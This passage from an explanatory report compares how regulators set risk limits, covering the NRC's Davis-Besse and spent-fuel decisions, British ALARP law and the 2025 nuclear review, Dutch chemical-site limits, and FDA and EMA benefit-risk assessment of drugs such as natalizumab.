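The NRC's estimate covered nozzles breaking off but left out corrosion of the head. The staff apparently assumed that leaking water would turn to steam at once and leave dry, harmless deposits. The nuclear engineers GAO consulted said the staff should have expected some of the boric acid to stay moist beneath the dry crust and become more concentrated. A 1987 industry study had found that the acid could corrode steel by up to four inches a year, and French plants had already found corrosion from leaking coolant.

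The staff seem to have been roughly right about the part of the risk they modeled. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), pointed out that the cracks were within the range the staff had predicted and that none was an immediate danger. The larger danger came from a scenario missing from the model, the problem critics of the Reactor Safety Study had raised in the 1970s.

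The staff also did not calculate an uncertainty range. The consultants thought a proper range would have been wide enough to make the estimate's value questionable. But a range based only on uncertainty about crack growth and operator error would have left out the corrosion.

An NRC inspector had been shown rust and boric acid on the head in 2000, and acid deposits had clogged the plant's air monitors. The inspectors didn't recognise what these warning signs could mean, and the NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it monitored the plant less closely. The leak at the cavity was probably about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit for leaks of unknown origin.

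The NRC also relied on information from a company that wanted to keep the reactor running. For more than a decade, FirstEnergy had put off a modification that would have made the head easier to inspect, mainly because of the cost. According to EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC*, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary later admitted that the government could prove the subsidiary's employees had knowingly misled the NRC about whether the plant was safe to run beyond December. PRA has no good way to include such behaviour. Regulatory Guide 1.174 acknowledges that analysts can't explicitly assess how an organisation's performance affects a plant's risk.

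### What was wrong with the decision

The estimate was too low because it left out corrosion, but it was still well above the guidelines. The imprecise limits gave the NRC some discretion, but an increase five times too large was not a borderline case. If the staff thought a short delay justified an exception, their own guidance required them to record the reasons.

The officials did not publish an explanation of the decision until a year later. The explanation included a four-page evaluation that did not fully show how the plant met the five principles. Officials also gave GAO different accounts of the estimate's role. Some had relied largely on it, one had ignored it, and another had wanted a shutdown because the data were too poor to show that a nozzle failure was unlikely enough. GAO found no guidance on how much weight to give the estimate against the other principles.

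The staff had also misunderstood one of FirstEnergy's promises. They thought an operator's only task would be to start the emergency cooling, and they considered this the measure that would significantly reduce the risk. After approving the delay, they learned that the operator would have other duties too. Meserve replied that this misunderstanding was quickly resolved and did not affect the risk assessment.

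The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, criticised the decision in December 2002. His report made three main criticisms:

- A wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown was a large part of the reason for the delay.
- The NRC seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. The staff believed they needed direct evidence of a leak to order a shutdown for breaking the rule against leaks, but only an inspection during a shutdown could provide it.
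- The staff had not documented the analysis behind their decision.

The commissioners accepted the criticism about documentation but rejected most of the rest. Meserve wrote on their behalf that the expert staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern that ruled out a short delay. He added that an order did not require absolute proof, and that it was unfair to judge the decision by corrosion nobody at the NRC knew about. GAO found no records that could confirm or refute the claim about FirstEnergy's costs. Given what the NRC knew, GAO did not necessarily question the decision itself, but it said the process lacked credibility.

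Meserve's point about hindsight is fair for the corrosion, but it does not explain why the NRC accepted a known risk above its guidelines without recording its reasons. However, a shutdown in December would have revealed the cavity only about seven weeks earlier. The corrosion had gone unnoticed for years, so the failures of modelling and inspection left people exposed for much longer than the decision did.

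GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance for shutdown decisions and develop a way to assess whether plant owners put safety first. The NRC rejected both recommendations, saying that its existing guidance was sufficient in the vast majority of cases and that assessments of an owner's safety culture were too subjective.

### When the NRC wants an owner to improve a plant

Regulatory Guide 1.174 applies when an owner asks for a change. When the NRC wants to impose a backfit, an improvement to an existing plant, the agency must justify it. Unless adequate protection requires the improvement, it must pass both the safety test and the cost test in the backfit rule.

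The staff first apply the safety test, using the safety goals. They then compare costs with benefits, which include avoided radiation doses and avoided damage to property outside the site. In its main analyses after Fukushima, the NRC valued each avoided person-rem at $2,000, twice the 1983 trial value.

The NRC can't normally require an improvement whose reduction in risk is small compared with the safety goals, even if the benefit exceeds the cost. For example, an improvement that costs $100,000 and would avoid 5 person-rem a year for 20 years has a benefit of $200,000, at $2,000 per person-rem, but could still fail this test. The safety goals therefore limit what the NRC can demand of owners, as well as guiding what it will accept from them.

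### Spent fuel after Fukushima

Reactor owners store used fuel in deep pools of water to cool it. If an earthquake drained a pool, the fuel could overheat and release radioactivity. After the Fukushima accident, the NRC considered making owners move older fuel to dry casks sooner, so the pools would hold less fuel.

An NRC official told the agency's advisory committee that the staff had examined whether the transfer would substantially improve safety, and had added a cost-benefit analysis to inform the commissioners. According to slides from the NRC (2014), the staff chose assumptions that increased the calculated benefit. The NRC's *COMSECY-13-0030 Staff Evaluation and Recommendation for Japan Lessons-Learned Tier 3 Issue* still found only a "minor or limited safety benefit" that did not warrant the cost. The advisory committee agreed that the comparison with the safety goals was adequate.

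A serious accident can barely register in that comparison. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pool fire would happen once in a million years and give the average person within 10 miles a 1 in 1,000 chance of fatal cancer. The risk to that person would be 1 in a billion per year, which is 2,000 times lower than the NRC's cancer objective, so removing it would make almost no difference by this measure. If the fire also caused $200 billion of damage, the average loss would be $200,000 a year, which would count in the cost-benefit analysis but not in a comparison with the health objectives.

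The staff also ran analyses that counted harm more than 50 miles away and doubled the value of each person-rem to $4,000. These assumptions can make an improvement look much more worthwhile. But a favourable result would not have been enough for the NRC to require the transfer, which also had to increase safety substantially.

In May 2014 the commissioners voted 4 to 1 against requiring faster transfer of spent fuel to dry casks, according to *NRC Decides Against Expedited Transfer of SNF to Dry Casks* (Dillon, 2014). In *Chairman Macfarlane's Comments on COMSECY-13-0030*, the chairman marked her vote both "approved" and "disapproved" and noted that the issue had last come up because of the terrorist attacks of September 2001. The safety goals exclude sabotage, so a comparison with them could not address the concern about terrorism.

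*Staff Requirements* (Bavol, 2014) records the Commission's instructions to its staff. They were to stop general studies of whether to require faster transfer, although the National Academy of Sciences had not finished its own study of spent fuel. They also had to explain why arranging fuel in the pool with eight cooler assemblies around each hot one would not substantially increase safety. If the arrangement offered some benefit, the staff were to describe it in a notice to owners, who could decide whether to use it.

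The backfit test usefully stops a regulator from imposing costly improvements that hardly reduce risk. But it can leave a cheap improvement undone because the plant's risk is already low. In Britain, the duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable would normally oblige the owner to make the $100,000 improvement.

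## Reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable

The British duty to reduce risk continues even when the risk is already low. It comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which obliges employers to protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually describe a risk reduced this far as ALARP, or "as low as reasonably practicable". An owner who wants to stop adding safeguards has to show that the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

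### The coal mine case and the burden of proof

Judges worked out what "reasonably practicable" means in a case about a mining death. The side of an underground road collapsed and killed a miner called Edwards, and his widow sued the National Coal Board. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every such road. An owner could escape liability only by proving that this had not been reasonably practicable.

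In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith of the Court of Appeal said that a mine owner had to weigh a risk against the "sacrifice" of money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner had done enough if there was a "gross disproportion" between the two and the risk was insignificant beside the sacrifice. The Coal Board argued that it couldn't afford to prop up every roadway in all its mines. It lost because it had not shown that securing the particular road in the case would have cost too much.

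The 1974 Act extended the test to almost all work and kept the burden of proof on the employer. In a criminal case, once the prosecutor shows that people were exposed to a risk, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. This makes sense because the employer knows what its safeguards cost and what other safeguards it considered. At Davis-Besse, NRC staff believed they needed direct evidence of a leak before they could order a shutdown. Under the British rule, the owner would have had to show that an earlier inspection was not reasonably practicable.

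The European Commission thought the British wording demanded too little of employers. The EU's directive on safety at work contains no such qualification, so in 2005 the Commission took Britain to the European Court of Justice. *Court accepts “reasonably practicable” qualification in British legislation on health and safety* (Agence Europe, 2007) reported that the court dismissed the case on 14 June 2007. The directive did not require no-fault liability, under which an employer would answer for every accident however careful it had been. The British test survived on fairly narrow grounds. *Being reasonable* (McDonald, 2007) pointed out that the court decided the Commission had not made a clear enough case, backed by evidence, for striking the test down.

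### Three bands of risk

The Act contains no number. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended in 1987 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear power. HSE produced the first version in February 1988. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* extended the approach to all industries, with three bands:

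| Band | Yearly risk of death to an individual | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | The activity should not continue, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between these limits and 1 in a million | The owner reduces the risk until it is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | The duty still applies, but regulators do not usually press for more |

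HSE also considers the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year.

Britain's upper limit on risk to the public is 200 times higher than the American goal for early deaths near a reactor, which is 1 in 2 million. But a British plant just below the limit has to keep reducing the risk, while an American plant that meets its goal has little more to do. Above the British limit, an operator normally cannot use cost to justify leaving the risk as it is.

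The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British nuclear sites, turns the bands into nine numerical targets. Each has a basic safety level, which a new plant should at least meet, and a much lower basic safety objective. For a person outside the site, the level for the total risk of death from accidents is 1 in 10,000 per year and the objective is 1 in a million. For accidents that would eventually kill 100 or more people, the level is 1 in 100,000 per year and the objective is 1 in 10 million.

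Other targets cover radiation from normal operation. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a report for the government by the economist John Fingleton and four colleagues, explains how ONR arrived at its objective for the public. It started with a risk of 1 in a million per year and used the linear no-threshold model, which puts the risk of fatal cancer at 5% per sievert of radiation:

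0.000001 ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) per year

The legal limit for the public is 1 mSv per year, 50 times higher. This limit and the one for workers, 20 mSv, are the only basic safety levels with legal force. The rest are ONR policy. ONR can let a plant that does not meet one of these policy levels keep running for a time, provided the owner has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term and has a plan to reduce it as soon as possible.

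An owner who meets an objective must still adopt a safer option if it is reasonably practicable. ONR's inspectors will normally stop examining the safety case once the objective is met, because their time is better spent elsewhere. The objective is therefore mainly a guide to how inspectors use their time, although owners have often treated it as a requirement.

### How much an owner has to spend

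Suppose 20 workers each face a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death from a piece of equipment, and a safety measure would halve that risk for 30 years. The expected number of deaths prevented is:

20 people × 30 years × 0.00005 = 0.03

At £2 million per death prevented, which is close to the value the British Treasury uses, the measure is worth £60,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it if it cost more than that. The gross disproportion test multiplies this limit by a factor that favours safety. If the factor is 3, the owner has to spend up to £180,000, so the measure is compulsory at £150,000 but not at £250,000.

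Neither the Act nor the courts have fixed the factor. Witnesses at the Sizewell B inquiry used factors from 2 to 10, with the highest for the largest risks. According to Fingleton, the nuclear industry in practice uses 10 for a plant at the basic safety level and 1 for a plant at the objective. The same £60,000 benefit could therefore justify spending from £60,000 to £600,000.

A multiplier is reasonable when the people who would pay for a safeguard are not the ones at risk, and it leaves some room for underestimates. But the answer still depends on the original risk estimate. Different teams' estimates for the same ammonia plant often differed more than tenfold, and a tenfold error would change the £180,000 to £18,000 or £1.8 million.

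### Why good practice usually decides the matter

Most employers never do this calculation. HSE expects them to start with "relevant good practice", meaning established standards and measures for controlling a particular hazard. A workshop that fits the standard guard to a saw has usually done enough, and one that leaves it off will find that hard to justify. The standard already reflects a judgement that the guard prevents enough injuries to justify its cost, so each workshop doesn't need to repeat the calculation.

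Owners of high-hazard plants may need to go further and compare the costs and benefits of extra measures. ONR accepts cost-benefit analysis as part of an argument that a risk is ALARP, but not as the whole argument. Fingleton found that nuclear companies often use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how much a measure would reduce risk, but seldom compare that reduction with the measure's cost. Most of their ALARP arguments are qualitative.

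Relying on good practice works well for familiar equipment but less well for a new technology, where there may be no established practice or an inspector may borrow one from a different design. Hitachi-GE had this problem when it sought approval for its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which holds spent fuel in a pool high in the building. Some ONR inspectors cited a rule at Sizewell B, a different type of reactor, that loads should be lifted no more than 30 centimetres. They raised alternatives, including a ramp that would have needed a structure 230 metres long, but some of the alternatives would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, so the test produced a sensible result, but only after a long and expensive argument.

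Good practice can also become steadily more demanding. If a company adds an unusually expensive safeguard to one plant, inspectors may expect it at the next one, even if nobody has found a new danger.

### Offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha

In the North Sea oil industry, regulators apply the duty to installations that differ too much for a single list of required equipment. On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform started a pump without knowing that a colleague had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked out and exploded, starting a disaster that killed 167 people. The platform's walls could resist fire but not a blast, and two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the connected pipelines.

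Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha shortly before the disaster, but Cullen found the visits too superficial to test how the company managed safety. The inspectors worked for the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for oil production. Cullen recommended moving their work to HSE and requiring every operator to produce a safety case.

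Regulations introduced in 1992 made this a legal requirement. The operator must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, assess the risks, and show that its safeguards reduce them to ALARP. HSE must accept the safety case before the installation can operate, and the operator must update it when circumstances change.

The rules leave many engineering decisions to this argument. For example, a valve on the seabed can cut off the gas in a pipeline if the pipe breaks near the platform. The valve may be clearly worthwhile on a long pipeline beside a crowded platform, but hard to justify on a short pipeline to a platform that people rarely visit. A prescriptive rule would have to require the valve on both or neither, or try to cover every case in between.

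Cullen did want one firm standard, for the refuge where workers could survive while they waited to escape. Under HSE's guidance, accidents should make the refuge unusable less than once in 1,000 years. That still allowed about a 2.5% chance of losing the refuge over a platform's 25-year life, and operators had to reduce the risk further where practicable.

### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is only as useful as the work behind it. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The design had contained this hazard for decades, and a recent safety case for the aircraft should have identified it.

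The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. His *Nimrod Review* (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems, the contractor that prepared most of it, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" when it handed over the work. The Ministry of Defence's project team accepted it anyway. Haddon-Cave thought the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. But 30 years of successful flying is weak evidence that the risk of a rare accident is low.

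Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand. He also recommended having the people who operate the equipment write them, and renaming them "risk cases" so that the writers would look for danger instead of trying to prove safety. Greenblatt later made a similar argument for AI risk reports.

The Nimrod failure happened partly because the ministry that accepted the safety case also operated the aircraft. But an independent regulator doesn't prevent the problem entirely. Fingleton reported in 2025 that British nuclear safety cases had become long documents written to satisfy ONR, and recommended returning them to their original purpose of helping the people who run the plant. An outside reviewer can reject a bad safety case, but also gives its writers a reason to include everything that might prevent an objection.

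### Fixed limits in the Netherlands

Dutch rules for chemical sites put much more weight on fixed limits. Analysts calculate individual risk as the chance that an accident at the site would kill someone who stood unprotected at one spot all year. The external safety decree of 2004 set a limit of 1 in a million per year for homes, schools and hospitals, with a transition period for existing sites.

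The Dutch also have a guideline for societal risk, the risk of killing many people at once. Accidents with at least 10 deaths should happen less than once in 100,000 years, and accidents with at least 100 deaths less than once in 10 million years, so an accident ten times as deadly should be 100 times rarer. For accidents with at least 50 deaths, the guideline is once in 2.5 million years, 500 times stricter than HSE's limit. But a local authority could accept a higher risk if it explained why.

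To check a site against these numbers, analysts have to use the program Safeti-NL and a government manual that specifies many of its inputs, such as how often a tank or pipe fails. Two competent analysts should therefore get similar answers, unlike the teams at the ammonia plant. But as with the American standard for reactor PRAs, both could be wrong in the same way.

The Environment and Planning Act, in force since January 2024, kept the individual limit but no longer requires authorities to calculate societal risk. Instead, they work with "attention areas" around a site, where a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could endanger people even indoors. Before they allow new buildings there, they have to consider how to protect the occupants, for instance with more distance, better escape routes or stronger walls. Attention areas make the decision easier to understand, because a mayor can picture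 a toxic cloud more easily than a frequency curve. But they show how far the harm could reach without showing how likely it is.

Either the British or the Dutch approach can require a risk reduction that the other does not. Suppose a site exposes 25 neighbours to a risk of 5 in a million per year, and removing the risk would cost £1 million. Over 30 years this would prevent 0.00375 deaths, worth £7,500, or £22,500 with a factor of 3. The British test would not require the spending, but the site would exceed the Dutch limit, so the owner would have to reduce the risk or the homes would have to be removed. If the risk were instead 0.8 in a million and a £500 valve would halve it for 30 years, the site would already meet the Dutch limit. The British test would still require the valve, because the reduction in risk is worth £600 even without a multiplier.

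People living near a Dutch site therefore have a clear limit on their risk that doesn't depend on the owner's costs, and developers know in advance what calculation they must pass. But some owners must spend a great deal to prevent very little harm, while others have less reason to make cheap improvements once they pass. Other Dutch rules, such as permit conditions, may still require those improvements. The British approach directs money to where it prevents more harm, but it leaves more to negotiation, and outsiders can't easily tell whether an owner has done enough.

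### The 2025 review of British nuclear regulation

By 2025 many people in the British nuclear industry thought the negotiation had gone wrong. Fingleton and his colleagues concluded that companies and regulators had focused on "as low as" and neglected "reasonably practicable". ALARP sometimes worked as a "ratchet", in which each reduction in risk led to a demand for another, even when the benefit was negligible.

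The review's main numerical example was the objective of 0.02 mSv a year for the public. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv. International guidance recommends planning for at most 0.3 mSv a year from a single source, 15 times the British objective. ONR's predecessor had lowered its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry were falling, although its estimates of the risk from radiation had hardly changed.

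Cost is a better guide to whether the objective is too strict than a comparison with natural radiation, because people may reasonably object to a small extra risk that somebody else imposes on them. Under the same 5% model, reducing a person's dose from 0.3 to 0.02 mSv lowers their yearly risk of fatal cancer by 14 in a million. At £2 million per death, that reduction is worth £28 a year. For 1,000 people, it would justify spending £28,000 a year, or somewhat more with a multiplier, but not a major redesign.

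Another example was the air filters that Hitachi-GE added to its design during the British assessment. They reduced the dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If that means the limit for the public, they cut each person's risk by 1 in 200 million per year, which is worth a penny a year. Even if 100,000 people got the full reduction for 60 years, the total would be £60,000. Fingleton calls the change expensive but gives no price for the filters.

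In both examples, the owner could have applied the existing test and refused to spend the money. The review says owners often agree to spend it because they expect an argument with the regulator to cost more than the safeguard. Some newcomers also worry about their reputation, and many owners have little financial reason to keep costs down. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, did argue for less demanding earthquake protection at a new facility, and saved about £94 million and nine months. This suggests that much of the problem comes from how companies and inspectors behave. ONR has acknowledged that industry and regulators sometimes interpreted the duty in ways that led to disproportionate results.

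The law is also unclear. In a Supreme Court judgment, Lord Mance called "gross disproportion" an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute, which require employers only to do what is reasonably practicable. Lawyers disagree about whether his comment is binding.

The review recommended three changes to the test:

- The government, instead of the regulators, should define tolerable risk for the nuclear industry.
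- Regulators should treat a risk in the broadly acceptable band as ALARP unless there are "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary".
- New legislation should replace gross disproportion with a test of proportionality. Decision-makers would consider the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people it could harm and the cost of the measure, and also whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity.

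The second change would save effort on trivial risks, but it could also let owners skip worthwhile measures where many people are exposed. Suppose a plant imposes a risk of death of 0.5 in a million per year on each of a million people. Over 40 years that would cause an average of 20 deaths, so a £10 million measure that removed the risk would be well worth its cost. But the risk to each person is broadly acceptable, so the owner could presume that it had done enough. It would then matter whether the number of people exposed counts as a compelling reason to do more.

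The last item in the proposed legislation would change the duty's purpose. At present, ALARP compares the cost of a safeguard with the harm it prevents, and mostly leaves out the activity's wider benefits. Fingleton argues that delay also does harm. One reactor at Hinkley Point C could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, but regulators can't consider this in individual decisions. Once a project's benefits can excuse a missing safeguard, however, the test becomes more like the weighing of benefits against risks in Anthropic's risk reports, and the safety of people near the plant depends more on who does the weighing.

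### The government's response and its critics

In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), the UK government promised to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. It was more cautious than the review about ALARP. It said it would define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation after consulting industry and trade unions, and that the definition must not reduce the protection of workers or the public. An expert panel would advise by June on how the nuclear industry should apply the three bands and whether to adopt the presumption about broadly acceptable risks. The government ruled out changing HSE's bands, the legal dose limits or the linear no-threshold model, which the American executive order had criticised.

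It also plans to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth in its work. This would address the review's complaint about the costs of delay, but it would also give a safety regulator reasons unrelated to safety for approving a project.

In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex object that the review took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given and never compared it with the alternatives. They argue that other low-carbon sources are generally cheaper and faster. If so, building reactors sooner avoids fewer emissions than a comparison with gas suggests, and delay does less harm. They also say that the review neglected the risk of rare but very severe accidents, and that readers can't easily check the evidence for its claims about ALARP.

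The last criticism is fair. The review left out references to the evidence behind its case studies so that people in the industry would speak openly. The filter and the fuel pool are persuasive examples, but outsiders can't tell how typical they are. The review also doesn't show how much of Britain's high construction cost comes from excessive safety measures.

The reforms have since fallen behind schedule. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports an end-of-September assessment by the Centre for British Progress, a think tank. It found that only 10 of the review's 47 recommendations had made significant progress, and that some of the promised clarifications, including those on defining risk, were more than 90 days late.

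ONR has moved ahead with its own guidance, publishing revised advice to help companies write clearer and more proportionate safety cases, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). On 30 September it issued a policy explaining that relevant good practice is a regulator's concept that the law does not prescribe. ONR also consulted over the summer on new Safety Assessment Principles, the guidance that contains its numerical targets. The final version is expected in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). ONR can revise its own targets, but only Parliament or the courts can settle whether an owner must spend grossly more than a safeguard is worth.

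## Weighing benefit against risk in drug approval

In drug approval, unlike under the British duty to reduce risk, the benefits matter as much as the risks, and the patients who take the risks usually receive the benefits. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, set no general limit on how dangerous a medicine may be.

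A single risk limit for all drugs would give absurd results. Suppose a drug kills 1 in 1,000 of the people who take it. If it treats a cancer and saves 100 of every 1,000 patients, it prevents 100 deaths for each one it causes. If it is a cold remedy and 10 million people take it, it kills 10,000 people who would have recovered within a week. Any limit loose enough to allow the cancer drug would also allow the cold remedy.

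### What the law requires

Under US law, the FDA can approve a new drug only if the drug is safe and effective for the use described on its label. The company must provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains that all drugs can have adverse effects, so showing that a drug is safe means showing that its benefits outweigh its risks. According to a report by an EMA committee, European law similarly requires regulators to refuse a medicine if its balance of benefit and risk is unfavourable or if there is too little evidence that it works.

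Regulators in the United States and Europe would reject a harmless drug with no benefit. They approve drugs for particular uses, so a drug can be acceptable only for patients who have tried every other treatment.

In 2012 Congress told the FDA to adopt a structured framework for weighing a drug's benefits against its risks, but specified that this did not change the criteria for approval. The 2023 guidance describing the framework is not binding, and companies can present their case in another way if they meet the legal requirements.

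### The FDA's framework

The framework has four parts and a conclusion:

| Part | What reviewers consider |
|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | How serious the disease is, whom it affects and which symptoms matter most |
| Current treatment options | How well existing treatments work, and which patients they fail |
| Benefit | How large, certain and lasting the effect is, and whether it matters to patients |
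| Risk and risk management | How severe, frequent and reversible the harms are, and whether doctors can predict or prevent them |
| Conclusions regarding benefit-risk | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks, given the disease and the alternatives |

For each of the four parts, reviewers record the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. A reader who disagrees with the decision can then see whether the dispute is about the facts or about their importance.

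How much risk the FDA will accept from a drug depends on the condition it treats and the alternatives. The agency tolerates more risk if patients have no other treatment, and less if safer drugs exist or if the people taking the drug are healthy, as with many preventive medicines. It also tolerates more uncertainty when a serious disease has no good treatments, and may then approve a drug while important questions remain open. For a rare disease, it may accept small trials because there are too few patients for large ones.

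If a drug's risks outweigh its benefits across all patients with a disease, the FDA can look for a narrower use in which the benefits outweigh the risks. Suppose a drug would help 100 of 1,000 patients and seriously harm 80. If a blood test showed that the 100 who benefit were all among 400 patients with a certain gene, and the harms were spread evenly across the 1,000, treating only those 400 would still help 100 people but seriously harm 32. A lower dose may also keep most of the benefit with less harm. If patients can tell early on whether a drug is helping, those who get no relief can stop before the risk builds up.

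The FDA weighs benefit against risk for the whole group of intended patients. It may refuse a drug that some of them would take, if the benefit is small for most patients and nobody can identify the few who would gain more. It considers studies of what patients value and which risks they would accept, but these studies can't make up for a lack of evidence that the drug works.

Some drugs also affect people who never agreed to take them. When the FDA weighs the risks of an opioid painkiller, it includes misuse, addiction and overdose by other people who might get hold of the pills. For drugs and vaccines for infectious diseases, it considers the risk of transmission.

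### The European effects table

The EMA's assessors summarise a medicine's main benefits and harms in an effects table. Each row names an effect, defines it, and gives the result for the medicine and for the comparison treatment, with notes on the strength of the evidence. According to the EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2014), the agency began piloting the table in September 2013 and aimed to include at least ten products. It later made the table standard practice. According to slides by the EMA's Kouroumalis, the table is meant to make the assessment more consistent and easier to communicate by making implicit judgements explicit.

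Assessors' common mistakes in the first year were including too much information, listing effects that had not influenced the decision, and counting the same benefit twice. In an example from the EMA, the table for an arthritis drug has one row for patients whose disease score fell below 2.6, which counts as remission, and another for those whose score fell to 3.2 or lower. Every patient in remission also appears in the second row, so a reader who treats the rows as separate benefits will think the drug is better than it is.

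The EMA's *Regulatory and methodological standards to improve benefit-risk evaluation of medicines* (2014) divides the work into describing the benefits and risks impartially and judging the balance between them. It calls the judgement perhaps the harder task. The table mainly helps with the description, since it doesn't show how many remissions would justify one serious infection.

### Numbers needed to treat and to harm

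The same arthritis example can show how regulators and doctors measure an effect. Sustained remission occurred in 28.9% of the patients who took the drug and 15.0% of those who took a placebo. (Both groups also took methotrexate, a standard treatment.) The absolute risk difference is the gap between the two:

28.9% − 15.0% = 13.9 percentage points

The number needed to treat is 1 divided by this difference, or 1 ÷ 0.139 ≈ 7. Doctors would have to treat about seven patients for one more to reach remission than would on placebo.

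The number needed to harm is the same calculation for a side effect. If serious infections occurred in 3% of patients on the drug and 1% on placebo, the difference of 2 percentage points would mean one extra infection for every 50 patients treated. Treating 1,000 people would produce 139 extra remissions and 20 extra infections, or about seven remissions for each infection. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how bad the infections are, how long the remissions last and what else the patients could take.

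Relative figures can be misleading without absolute ones. A drug that halves the risk of a stroke prevents one stroke for every 10 patients if their risk was 20%, but only one for every 1,000 if it was 0.2%. The side effects may be equally common in both groups. In its guidance, the FDA recommends that companies report both the relative and the absolute effect for outcomes that either happen or don't.

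### Why a score rarely decides

Some analysts have tried to combine all of a drug's effects into one number. In the most common method, multi-criteria decision analysis, assessors score each drug from 0 to 100 on every important effect. They then weight the effects by importance and add up the weighted scores.

Assessors who agree on the trial results can still rank two drugs differently if they weigh remission and safety differently. For example, arthritis drug A might score 80 for remission and 40 for safety, while drug B scores 50 and 80. If remission gets 60% of the weight and safety 40%, drug A wins by 64 to 62. If each gets half, drug B wins by 65 to 60. Patients in severe pain may choose different weights from patients with mild symptoms.

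The EMA tried such models with its assessors in five meetings. One of its reports suggested using them when decision-makers disagree about a major benefit or risk, because the weights can show what they disagree about. But few regulators or companies use quantitative methods routinely, according to *Benefit-risk balance for medicinal products* (2025), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). CIOMS, which brings together experts from regulators, industry and universities, complained in 1998 that there was "no defined and tested algorithm" for combining benefits and risks.

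The 2025 report, which replaces the 1998 one, still doesn't provide such a formula. It recommends a structured description for every assessment, with calculations added for more complex problems. It also recommends that companies plan for comparing benefits and risks when they design their trials, involve patients throughout, and keep reassessing the balance for as long as the product is on sale.

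The FDA takes a similar view of scores. Its guidance says that extra analyses may inform a decision but don't determine it, and that they can't make up for necessary data that a drug's trials failed to collect. This resembles the NRC's risk-informed approach, except that the FDA has no numerical guidelines to compare a result with.

### Natalizumab: approval, withdrawal and return

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, is a monthly infusion for multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord. *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk* (Temple, 2014) describes the drug's history from the FDA's side. The FDA approved it in November 2004 based on one year of trial data and required the company to provide two-year results later. Natalizumab reduced the rate of relapses by about 68% compared with placebo, and by about 55% when added to interferon, one of only two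 existing treatments. It also had a strong effect on disability.

In February 2005 the FDA learned that two patients in the natalizumab trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables. A common virus causes it, normally in people with weak immune systems. One patient had taken natalizumab for 28 months and the other for 36, both with interferon. Four months after the approval, the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, stopped selling the drug and suspended all trials of it.

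The company then re-examined the trial patients. It found no more cases among 1,869 people with MS, who had been treated for 120 weeks on average, but did find a third case in a patient with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. That made 3 cases among about 3,000 patients, or about 1 in 1,000.

The estimate was based on only three cases, so chance alone gives it a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 340. Temple called the rate a "major uncertainty" because few people had taken natalizumab for more than two years, and nobody knew whether the risk would keep rising after that.

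By then the two-year results had confirmed the benefit. In March 2006 the FDA consulted an advisory committee of outside experts. The committee heard from patients who knew that the infection could kill them and still strongly wanted the drug back. Its members unanimously supported the drug's return but disagreed about who should get it. Psychiatric Times reported that 5 of the 12 opposed allowing it as a first treatment.

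The FDA brought natalizumab back in June 2006 with much stricter conditions than before. It was now generally only for patients with relapsing MS who had not responded to another treatment or could not tolerate one, and they could not combine it with other drugs that affect the immune system. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* describes the restricted distribution programme, called TOUCH:

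- Only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could handle the drug, and only enrolled patients could receive it.
- Doctors had to obtain a brain scan before treatment, to help them distinguish a later infection from MS.
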